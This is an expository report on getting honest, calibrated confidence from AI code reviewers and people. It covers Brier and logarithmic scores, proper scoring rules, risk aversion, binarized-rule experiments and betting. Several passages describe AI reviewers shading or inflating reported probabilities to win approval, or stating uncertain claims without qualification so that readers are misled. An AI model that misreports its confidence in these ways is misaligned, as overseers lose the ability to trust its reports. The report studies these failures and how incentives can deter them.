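# Eliciting honest confidence from AI agents and reviewers: bets, scoring rules and calibration leaderboards

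## Honest, calibrated and accurate: three different things

Confidence elicitation means asking a person or a machine how likely a claim is to be true, in a way that makes the answer useful. Weather forecasters have argued about how to do this for well over a century, because one day's weather can't prove a 70% chance of rain right or wrong, yet some forecasters plainly give better probabilities than others. The same problem now arises with AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write code, judge papers and forecast events, often as agents that work through many steps on their own, and people who rely on that work want to know how far to trust each piece.

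A reporter makes a claim and attaches a probability to it. Later, someone finds out whether the claim was true, which is called settlement. A scoring rule then turns the probability and the outcome into a score, which goes into the reporter's record. In a bet, the reporter gains or loses money or points instead of receiving a score.

Suppose an AI code reviewer reads a patch (a proposed change to a program) from a programmer or another AI agent and states the probability that it is free of bugs. The maintainers then run a set of tests that the reviewer never saw, and count the patch as free of bugs if it passes them all. Real tests miss some bugs, so strictly speaking the reviewer is forecasting whether the patch will pass the tests.

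A reviewer believes a patch will pass with probability p and reports probability r. The report is honest if r = p, whether or not the patch passes. The reviewer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the patches it gives 70% pass. Resolution is how well its probabilities separate the patches that pass from those that fail.

### Five reviewers and a hundred patches

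The commonest score for such reports comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page paper by a meteorologist at the U.S. Weather Bureau. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (r - \text{outcome})^2$$

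A lower Brier score is better. A report of 90% confidence that a patch will pass scores 0.01 if it passes and 0.81 if it fails. A report of 60% scores 0.16 if it passes and 0.36 if it fails, and a report of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

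Now give five reviewers the same hundred patches, of which sixty pass.

| Reviewer | Belief | Report | Honest | Calibrated | Separates good from bad | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% on every patch | 90% on every patch | yes | no | no | 0.33 |
| Overconfident, shades its reports | 90% on every patch | 60% on every patch | no | yes | no | 0.24 |
| Base rate only | 60% on every patch | 60% on every patch | yes | yes | no | 0.24 |
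| Discerning | 90% on 60 patches (54 pass), 15% on 40 (6 pass) | same as belief | yes | yes | yes | 0.105 |
| Discerning, shades its reports | same as the discerning reviewer | 60% where it believes 90%, otherwise its belief | no | no | yes | 0.159 |

The overconfident reviewer sincerely reports a confidence that is too high. Its shading twin holds the same inflated belief but says 60%, perhaps because it was instructed to sound modest, so its record is perfectly calibrated even though every report is dishonest. The base-rate reviewer is honest and calibrated, but it can't help a maintainer who has time to recheck forty patches decide which forty to pick. Brier also noted that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show that forecasts are useful, since one also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%.

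The average Brier score exactly equals the unpredictability of the outcomes, minus resolution, plus miscalibration. With sixty passes in a hundred, unpredictability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and no reviewer can change it. The discerning reviewer's resolution subtracts 0.135, and the overconfident reviewer's miscalibration adds (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. The score does not measure honesty, because the calculation does not use the reviewers' beliefs.

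Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three kinds of goodness in weather forecasts: consistency (the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment), quality (the match between forecasts and observations), and value to the people who use them. Consistency is what we would call honesty. Brooks and Doswell (1996) note that it is the only kind wholly under the forecaster's control, and that outsiders can hardly ever verify it. They leave it out of their own evaluation because they had no access to what the forecasters thought.

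A score can give the reporter a reason to be honest. A reviewer that believes 90% expects an average Brier score of 0.09 if it says 90% and 0.18 if it says 60%. The shading reviewer in the table scored better than the sincere reviewer with the same belief only because that belief was wrong. Given what it believed, it should have expected shading to worsen its score. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best only at r = p.

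People also use "accurate" for the share of answers a system gets right, but that share is a poor guide to the quality of its probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence in 15 models on 200 questions, found that the model with the most right answers was not the best calibrated, and that several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a calibrated guesser.

### The reviewer in practice

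In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer very close to the imaginary one. They had an agent write a patch for each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding software-engineering problems. They then asked a second agent, running on the same model, to inspect the patched code and give the probability that it was correct. The reviewing agents could not run the tests.

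| Model | Average report | Patches that passed | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.36 |

A reviewer that answered 50% for every patch would have scored 0.25, better than all three. Resolution was also poor. For a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing patch, the chance that the passing one had the higher reported probability was between 51% and 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models date from around the turn of 2026 and the sample is small, at about a hundred patches, but the gaps between reported probability and pass rate are far too wide to be explained by chance.

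The same experiment shows that calibration can improve without resolution, the ability to tell good patches from bad ones. When the researchers told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving a number, calibration improved for every model. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence by about the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), so it was no better at telling them apart. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on passing ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. This suggests that both got better at telling them apart, although neither difference is statistically significant. Even the reviewers told to look for bugs scored worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

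Part of the trouble may be that "free of bugs" is a claim about every part of a patch at once, so one missed edge case makes it false. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents' confidence was reliable for a specific requirement but not for a whole patch. A reviewer could judge each requirement well and still badly overrate the patch. For example, if a patch has to meet twenty independent requirements and each has a 97% chance of being right, the patch has only a 54% chance of passing.

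### Whether a language model has a belief to report

None of this shows whether those reviewers were insincere or just mistaken. We at least assume that a human reviewer had a belief, which the report either matched or didn't. Whether a language model has one is disputed, and the answer depends partly on where one looks for it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort researchers' methods for attributing confidence to these models into three kinds.

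A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible token. One way to measure a reviewer's confidence is therefore to ask "Is this patch free of bugs, true or false?" and read the probability of "True" (the token-probability reading). Another is to measure agreement among repeated samples by asking the question a hundred times, starting afresh each time. If 75 of the answers are "true", the confidence is 75%. A third is to ask the model for a number and use the number it states.

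Keeling and Street find a problem with each of the three ways of measuring a model's confidence. Token probabilities attach to words, whereas beliefs concern propositions. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same proposition, "probably" partly affirms it, and rewording the question changes the probabilities. Agreement among samples depends on settings the user picks, such as temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a low enough temperature, almost any model's answers will agree. Using the temperature from training removes the arbitrariness, but they still see no established mechanism by which a belief would show up in the spread of answers. The confidence number a model states is itself a sample, so it depends partly on luck. They conclude that language models plausibly have degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual measurements might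 miss such beliefs even if they exist.

The three readings can also give different results for the same model. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested all three on one open model with 1,500 factual questions. Stated numbers and token probabilities clustered near certainty whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement across 16 samples used the whole range and ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 83% of the time, against 56% and 60% for the other two. But on 31% of two-step questions, agreement showed *less* confidence after the researchers supplied the answer to the first step. This violates the laws of probability, since supplying that answer can only make the question easier. Matta and colleagues say the test cannot show whether the model's beliefs are incoherent or the samples fail to reflect them.

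Newer evidence on the other side comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which put 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the villain in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers assumed that all of a model's answers about a case depended on a single hidden number, its degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. For the best of them, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weak models did much worse on both measures.

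*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to conflict with that, because it found that models frequently bet against their own stated confidence. But the models it tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older, and Smolin and Wilder find that coherence rises with capability. The tests also differ, because Pal and colleagues showed the models a market's odds when asking for the bet, which may have changed what the models believed as well as how they bet.

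The remaining disagreement is philosophical. On one view, a system believes something if supposing that it does predicts its behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder have already made most of the case that models have beliefs in this sense. On another view, a belief is an inner state that causes behaviour, so predicting the behaviour well does not settle whether the system has the belief. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Calibration would not convince the sceptic either, because a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person, as Stephanie Lin and colleagues remark in a passage quoted by Keeling and Street.

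Arguments about incentives need only the thinner notion of belief: a fairly stable quantity that governs both the numbers a model states and the choices it makes. If a model has no such quantity, as may be true of weaker models, it makes little sense to call its reports honest or dishonest, though their calibration can still be measured.

This may be why papers use "honesty" in incompatible ways. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use it to mean accurately reporting one's beliefs, as this report does, and warn that rewarding it directly may be impossible if AI systems have no interpretable beliefs. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses it for confidence that matches the model's rate of correct answers, which is calibration. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*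 (2026) measures "faithful calibration", the match between how decisive a model's wording sounds and how confident it is internally. This is closer to honesty than to calibration, provided one trusts the measure of internal confidence.

### Assertions and probabilities

Code reviewers seldom give only a number, and the statements they write, such as "this patch fixes the issue", imply a level of confidence that nobody has specified. One maintainer may take an approval to mean near certainty, while another takes it to mean "more likely right than wrong". A reviewer who thinks the patch has a 70% chance of working can honestly report 70% to both, but approving the patch would mislead the first maintainer and not the second. An honest assertion can also be false, if the reviewer was sure and the patch fails anyway.

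*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes how a model can be calibrated and still mislead its reader. A model that is 60% sure when the steam engine was invented may state the date without qualification. Its probabilities can be perfectly calibrated, but the reader sees only the prose and comes away certain. The paper by Kaddour and colleagues opens with a reviewer that gives a patch a 92% chance of being correct and calls it "a correct and complete fix". The patch fails. The reviewer receives a Brier penalty of 0.85 for the 92% estimate, but no penalty for the sentence, which left out the 8% chance of failure.

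## Scores that make the honest probability the best report

A maintainer who wants honest probabilities from a reviewer can attach points to them. An obvious scheme awards r points if the patch passes and 1 − r points if it fails, so that a reviewer who reports 70% earns 0.7 for a pass and 0.3 for a failure. This linear score looks fair, but a reviewer with belief p expects

$$p\,r + (1-p)(1-r) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,r$$

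points from it. The report appears only in the last term. If p is above one half, raising r always raises the expected points, so the best report is 100%. If p is below one half, the best report is 0%. A reviewer that believes 70% expects 0.58 points for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%. Scoring by the absolute gap between report and outcome has the same fault, because that gap is just one minus the linear score.

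Strict properness rules this out. Write S(r, 1) for the points a report earns if the claim comes true and S(r, 0) for the points it earns if the claim turns out false. The rule is strictly proper if, for every belief p, the expected score

$$p\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,S(r,0)$$

is higher at r = p than at any other report. A rule is merely proper if the honest report is among the best but may tie with others. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example that pays 1 if the report was on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes 75% can't do better than to say 75%, but would earn exactly as much by saying 60% or 90%.

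### What a misreport costs

The Brier score passes the strict test. A reviewer with belief p who reports r expects a penalty of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)\,r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The first term is the reviewer's uncertainty about the outcome, which doesn't depend on the report. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise.

The penalty for shading a report is very small. Shading by 0.1 worsens the score by 0.01 on average, and shading by 0.05 worsens it by 0.0025. The score on a single patch can land anywhere between 0 and 1, so luck easily hides the difference. Suppose two reviewers both believe, correctly, that each patch has a 90% chance of passing, but the first reports 90% and the second reports 80%. The second loses 0.03 to the first on every pass but gains 0.17 on every failure. Over ten independent patches, the second finishes ahead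 whenever two or more fail, which happens 26% of the time. Over a hundred patches, the second needs at least sixteen failures, which has about a 4% chance of happening. Multiplying all the scores by a hundred increases the penalty for dishonesty, but it magnifies the effect of luck just as much.

Because small misreports lose so little score, a small outside reward can also make misreporting worthwhile. The expected loss grows with the square of the distortion, whereas an outside reward such as approval may grow in proportion to it, in which case the reward exceeds the loss for any small enough distortion. If a reviewer gains the equivalent of 0.02 points of approval for every 0.1 it adds to its report, its best report is 0.1 above its belief. Lovén (2026), in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, finds the same quadratic loss in a mathematical model of AI systems that humans oversee by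 scoring their reports. In that model, honesty is the best policy for a system that maximises its expected score, but Lovén leaves out systems with other incentives, which can make misreporting the better policy.

### The logarithmic score

The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which looks only at the probability the reporter gave to what actually happened. The penalty is −ln r if the claim comes true and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. The expected penalty is

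$$-p\ln r - (1-p)\ln(1-r)$$

and its slope in r, which is −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), is negative below p, zero at p and positive above it. So this score is strictly proper too. Misreporting costs

$$p\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

a quantity known in information theory as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report.

The two scores differ most near certainty:

| Report | Brier penalty if true | Brier penalty if false | Log penalty if true | Log penalty if false |
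|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, a reviewer who was wrong at 99.9% confidence does hardly worse than one who was wrong at 99%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for being wrong grows by 2.3 each time the stated chance of failure shrinks by a factor of ten. The two scores behave similarly in the middle of the range. Compared with reporting honestly, someone who believes 50% and says 40% loses on average 0.01 under the Brier score and 0.02 under the logarithmic score. But someone who believes 99.99% and says 99%, overstating the risk of failure a hundredfold, loses 0.0001 under the Brier score and 0.0095 under the logarithmic score.

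The better score therefore depends on the use. A maintainer deciding which patches to recheck first may not need to distinguish a 1% chance of failure from a 0.01% chance. That difference matters a great deal to someone judging whether a disaster is rare enough, and the Brier score gives almost no reason to get it right. The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single failure at a stated 100% brings an infinite penalty, which no later successes can offset. An organiser can prevent this by capping reports at 99%, but then everyone who is surer than that has to report 99% as well.

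### One recipe for every proper score

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and a single construction produces all of them. Liu and Saona credit it to Savage (1971), who proved it for finitely many outcomes, and to Gneiting and Raftery (2007), who extended it to general probability spaces. For a claim that is either true (x = 1) or false (x = 0), a score is proper exactly when one can write it as

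$$S(r,x) = G(r) + g(r)\,(x-r)$$

where G is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and g(r) is the slope of G at r. (If G has a kink at r, any line that touches the graph there without crossing above it will do.) The score is strictly proper if G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches.

The graph of G is a bowl-shaped curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The tangent to the curve at the reported probability determines the score, which is the tangent's height at 1 if the claim is true and its height at 0 if the claim is false. A reporter with belief p expects the average of these two scores, weighted by p and 1 − p, which is the tangent's height at p. The curve lies above each tangent except at the point where they touch, so the tangent drawn at p is the highest one at p, and reporting p honestly gives the best expected score. Any other report lowers the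 expected score by the gap at p between the curve and that report's tangent.

Choosing G(r) = −r(1 − r) gives the Brier score, and choosing G(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) gives the logarithmic score, both with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The second curve gets steeper without limit as r approaches 0 or 1, which is why the logarithmic score's penalty can be infinite.

The picture also shows that no other choice of bowl gives small misreports a large penalty everywhere. The slope of a tangent is the difference between the two payments. If payments have to stay between 0 and 1, the slope can only go from −1 to 1, a total change of at most 2. For two beliefs 0.1 apart, the expected loss from reporting the first while holding the second, plus the loss from the reverse, is 0.1 times the change in slope between them. There are ten such steps from 0 to 1, so the twenty losses add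 up to at most 0.2, or 0.01 each on average. Under the Brier score, paid out as 1 − (r − outcome)², every one of them is exactly 0.01. Another score can make the loss larger at some beliefs only by making it smaller at others.

So far the reviewer's belief has been fixed, but a reviewer can also work to improve it. An honest reporter's expected score is the height of the bowl at its belief, and because the bowl curves upwards, learning something that moves the belief raises the expected score. The size of the gain depends on the bowl's shape. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies an expert who has to predict a biased coin and may first flip it as often as it likes, at a fixed cost per flip. All proper rules reward this expert for reporting its true estimate, but some reward precision more than others.

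Payment rules can differ widely in how strongly they reward investigation. Say a reviewer starts at 50%, and an inspection would move its belief to either 75% or 25%, each equally likely. If the maintainer pays $100 × (1 − (r − outcome)²), the inspection raises the expected payment from $75 to $81.25, so the reviewer will put up to $6.25 worth of effort into it. If the maintainer instead pays $100 for being on the right side of 50%, the inspection raises the expected payment from $50 to $75, so it is worth $25 to the reviewer. The second scheme gives four times the incentive to inspect but no incentive to report the exact probability. Liu and Saona show more generally that when payments have a floor and a ceiling, a rule that treats all reports on the same side of the starting belief alike can give the strongest incentive to investigate.

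### Reporters who dislike risk

Everything above assumes that the reporter wants to maximize expected points. If the points are money, many people would accept a lower average payout to avoid a bad result, and a strictly proper score can then reward them for reporting a probability they don't believe.

Liu and Saona describe an investor who uses the same formula to pay an analyst for the probability that a project will succeed. In dollars, the payment could be $100 × (1 − (r − outcome)²). An analyst who believes the probability is 75% and reports it gets $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, so they expect $81.25 on average. Reporting 50% pays $75 whatever happens. A sufficiently cautious analyst will report 50% to get the certain $75.

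Less cautious analysts move their reports only part of the way toward 50%. Suppose every doubling of the payment is worth the same to the analyst, a standard model of risk aversion known as logarithmic utility. To this analyst, the honest report is worth as much as a guaranteed $77.50. The best report is about 66%, which pays $88.30 or $56.70 and is worth as much as a guaranteed $79. The investor then mistakes 66% for the analyst's belief. But an analyst with the same risk aversion who thinks of the payment as an addition to $10,000 in savings would report 74.9%. The distortion is serious only if the stakes are large compared with what the reporter has, or if the reporter considers each payment in isolation.

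An investor who knows how the analyst values money can undo the distortion by bending the payments the other way. For the analyst with logarithmic utility, paying $100 × e^(−(r − outcome)²) works, because the logarithm of that payment is a constant minus the Brier score. Liu and Saona work this out for exponential utility, under which a person's attitude to a gamble does not change with wealth and a single number θ measures the aversion to risk. The proper payments are then

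$$s(r,x) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\big[G(r) + g(r)(x-r)\big]$$

This is Savage's construction inside a logarithm. G is now positive, and it is shaped like a dome instead of a bowl because a higher value inside the logarithm means a lower payment.

The investor has to know θ to use this formula, and usually won't. Liu and Saona therefore ask which payments keep honesty optimal for every value of θ. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, only two kinds do. One kind ignores the report. The other pays more if the outcome the analyst called more likely occurs, and less if it does not. So a fixed schedule of money payments that keeps honesty optimal at any degree of this risk aversion can reveal only which side of 50% the analyst's belief is on. They cite a similar result by Lambert (2011) for a wider class of preferences, and also note previous work showing that the investor can elicit exact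 probabilities if the payment is a gamble for a fixed prize.

### Paying in lottery tickets

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turned that idea into a general method. The reporter states a probability and the outcome becomes known. The experimenter then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the reporter wins a fixed prize if the squared error (r − outcome)² is smaller than the number drawn. The Brier score has become a chance of winning, equal to 1 − (r − outcome)². For a reporter with belief p, the overall chance is

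$$1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

which is highest at r = p. Since the reporter can only end up with the prize or without it, there are no middling payments to play safe with, and attitudes to risk drop out. The reporter does not even have to maximise expected utility. Preferring a higher chance of the prize to a lower one is enough. The method does fail if the reporter has a personal stake in the event, for instance a programmer who loses a bonus if the patch fails, but that defeats every scoring rule unless the experimenter knows the reporter's preferences completely.

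There was some reason to doubt that the binarized rule would work on real people, because Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) had found that paying in lottery tickets made subjects behave less like maximisers of expected value than paying in cash. Hossain and Okui tested the rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University in a working-paper version of *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009). The students saw how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, and reported the chance that a ball drawn at random would have a given colour. After ten practice rounds, each student did one round for cash under the quadratic rule (the Brier score paid in money) and one under the binarized rule.

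The correct answer was known in every case. The average squared error, in squared percentage points, was 170 under the quadratic rule and 106 under the binarized rule, so typical errors were about 13 and 10 points. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result in a near replication that gave each participant only one of the two rules.

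But the binarized rule did not remove the pull towards 50%. When the true probability rose by ten points, honest reports would have risen by ten too. Instead they rose on average by 8.4 points under the quadratic rule (the Brier score paid in cash) and by 9.2 under the binarized rule. Hossain and Okui had shown that the binarized rule was better than the quadratic rule, but not that either one made people more honest than they would have been if nobody had mentioned the payments.

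### What happened when researchers showed people the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for example eight in ten, and asked them to state the probability that the urn was red. The students only had to repeat the number. In each of ten rounds, they also made further guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn, and the binarized rule decided whether they won $8.

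The experiment had several versions with about 60 students each. In every version the researchers truthfully told the students that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, but the versions differed in what else the students learned about the payments. At one extreme, the screen showed the chances of winning for any number they were considering, both if the urn was red and if it was blue. At the other, they got no further details.

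| What students learned about the payments | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the given chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| How the prize draw works, without the chances | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the details of the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Half of the students who weren't shown these details repeated the given number in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who were. The false reports missed by 17 points on average, so they weren't accidental clicks. They leaned towards 50% only among students who saw the details.

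A fifth group of students started without details, but after each round they saw the chances of winning that their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, apparently because they were learning to misreport.

A student who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 80% will win with 96% probability if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. Because red is four times as likely as blue, this lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, which on an $8 prize is worth eight cents. It tempted students because it gives up only five points if the urn is red and gains fifteen if it is blue. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance either way, and some students wrote afterwards that they had stuck to 50% for that reason.

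Risk aversion in the usual sense does not explain this. In theory the binarized rule makes it irrelevant, and the students' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict who misreported. Judging by how much the calculator helped, Danz and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the false reports on uneven chances to students failing to combine the two numbers correctly. They attribute another 37% to other effects of the incentives, such as students wanting a decent chance of winning whichever urn it was. The remaining 38% would have occurred anyway, since they also occurred when nobody saw the numbers.

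To check that the incentives themselves were the cause, the researchers offered 162 other participants the same pairs of chances as a plain choice between lottery tickets, without asking for a probability. Most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the chance of red was 20%, half of the participants chose a more balanced pair than the best one. The quadratic rule did no better in a separate online test, where 39.2% of reports on uneven chances were false when participants saw the incentives and 25.6% when they did not.

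Danz and colleagues also tested people's beliefs about themselves, since repeating a number is an odd task and people might take more care with beliefs of their own. They reran a well-known study in which men and women solve addition problems and estimate their chances of winning a tournament. Without payment details, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did, much as in the original study. When the details were shown, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. Researchers who had used only the second version would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

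These incentives were small, and a prize of $8,000 might have made people think more carefully. But in a later review of such tests, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers. That conclusion applies to people who read about a payment scheme and then decide what to say. When developers use the Brier score as a training reward, the scores the model receives shape its behavior, so how the scoring rule is explained matters much less.

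The best reports came from students who took it on trust that accuracy would pay, and only one of the 60 who got no details asked to see them afterwards. But Danz and colleagues find it jarring to recommend incentives that work only if nobody looks at them closely. For human reviewers, describing the prize draw in words is a reasonable compromise. In Danz and colleagues' description, the computer draws two random numbers. If the event happens, the reporter wins if the report is above the smaller number. If it doesn't happen, the reporter wins if the report is below the larger one. This gives exactly the same chances as the binarized rule, so a mathematically minded reporter can verify that honesty is best, and other reporters don't have to see a table of numbers that might tempt them to misreport.

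They also suggest asking for less than an exact probability. A maintainer who will recheck every patch with less than an 80% chance of passing doesn't need the exact number. The maintainer can let the reviewer choose between an 80% chance of a prize and winning the same prize if the patch passes. A reviewer who believes the patch has a 90% chance of passing but chooses the 80% chance lowers its chance of winning by ten percentage points, ten times what it would lose under the binarized rule by reporting 80%.

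## Which bets reveal a probability

A bet at fixed odds reveals only whether a reviewer's probability is above or below a threshold. For example, a reviewer who chooses a prize that depends on the patch passing over a lottery with an 80% chance of the same prize reveals only that it thinks the patch is more than 80% likely to pass. Or suppose the maintainer sells a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the patch passes and nothing if it fails. A reviewer who thinks the patch has an 80% chance of passing expects to gain 10 cents and buys the ticket. Reviewers who put the chance at 71% or 99% buy it too.

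The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in his essay *Truth and Probability* (1926), and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, based their accounts of probability on betting. They looked for the price at which a person switches from buying a bet to refusing it. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a course text on decision theory, someone believes a claim to degree x if they would pay up to £x for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true, and would also sell such a ticket for £x. Ramsey and de Finetti saw that these prices have to obey the laws of probability. A reviewer who would pay 70 cents for a $1 ticket on a patch passing and 40 cents for a $1 ticket on it failing can end up paying $1.10 for two tickets that together always return $1.

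The switching price equals the bettor's belief only if a dollar is worth the same to the bettor whether or not the claim comes true. A homeowner who pays $1,000 for $200,000 of fire insurance may think the chance of a fire is far below 0.5%, because money would matter much more after a fire. Similarly, suppose a reviewer believes a patch has an 80% chance of passing but would value a dollar four times as much if it failed. A dollar paid if the patch passes is then worth as much to the reviewer as a dollar paid if it fails (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4), so the reviewer accepts the same bets as someone who believes 50% and values a dollar equally in both cases. A programmer whose bonus depends on the patch may also value a dollar differently depending on whether it passes. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) concludes that no payment scheme can solve this problem without assuming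 that such differences don't exist.

In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) accepts this objection in theory but points out that scoring rules have produced informative probabilities in weather forecasting, economic forecasting and risk analysis. The rest of this section makes the assumption, since a reviewer with no other interest in the patch comes close to satisfying it.

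### Choosing how much to stake

It may seem that a maintainer could learn more by letting the reviewer decide how much to bet. At even odds, a reviewer who stakes m points wins m if the patch passes and loses m if it fails. A risk-neutral reviewer, one who cares only about the expected number of points, expects a profit of

$$p\,m - (1-p)\,m = (2p-1)\,m$$

If p is above one half, every extra point staked adds to the expected profit, so the reviewer stakes the maximum whether p is 51% or 99%. If p is below one half, it stakes nothing, or bets the maximum on failure if the maintainer allows that. The bet is equivalent to the linear score, with the stake in place of the report. Changing the odds only moves the threshold. If a winning bet pays three points of profit for each point staked, the reviewer bets the maximum whenever p is above 25%.

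A bettor who dislikes risk does vary the stake. Take a reviewer with logarithmic utility, and let f be the fraction of its money that it stakes at even odds. It chooses f to maximise

$$p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

The slope is zero when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, derived this fraction in 1956 as the stake that makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run. A reviewer who believes 80% stakes 60% of its money, and a maintainer who sees that stake can recover the belief as (1 + 0.6)/2. If one writes the stake as f = 2r − 1, the expression above becomes

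$$\ln 2 + p\ln r + (1-p)\ln(1-r)$$

which is the logarithmic score plus a constant. So choosing a Kelly stake amounts to reporting a probability under the logarithmic score.

The maintainer can recover the reviewer's belief from the stake only by knowing the reviewer's attitude to risk. In a standard model, a more cautious bettor with relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1 stakes one third on a belief of 80%. A maintainer who assumed logarithmic utility would infer a belief of 67% from that stake.

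The maintainer must also know how much money the reviewer has. Suppose the reviewer has logarithmic utility and holds $100 in its betting account and $10,000 elsewhere. The Kelly fraction applies to the whole $10,100, so the reviewer will stake the entire account at any belief above about 50.5%. Staking the entire account then reveals only that the reviewer's belief is above a threshold, as it does for a risk-neutral bettor.

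### Letting chance set the price

The maintainer could instead ask for the switching price directly. But if the reviewer then has to pay the price it names, it will name less than it thinks the ticket is worth so that it can expect a profit.

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, devised a procedure that removes this motive. They used it to measure how much people valued gambles, and experimenters now often use it to measure what people would pay for a product. In the version that *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) defines, a buyer states a value and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated value, the buyer buys the product at that price. The stated value determines whether the buyer gets the product but doesn't affect its price.

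To elicit a probability, the maintainer makes the product a ticket that pays 1 if the patch passes. The reviewer reports r, and a random number generator draws a price q between 0 and 1, with every price equally likely. The reviewer buys the ticket whenever q is at most r. A reviewer with belief p makes an expected profit of p − q on each ticket it buys, so before the draw it expects

$$\int_0^r (p-q)\,dq = pr - \frac{r^2}{2} = \frac{p^2}{2} - \frac{(r-p)^2}{2}$$

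The slope of expected profit in r is p − r, so the best report is r = p. Suppose a reviewer believes the probability is 80%. If it reports 60%, it misses tickets priced between 60 and 80 cents, which were worth buying. If it reports 90%, it buys tickets priced between 80 and 90 cents at an average expected loss of 5 cents. Prices fall in that range a tenth of the time, so exaggerating by ten points costs an average of half a cent on a $1 ticket.

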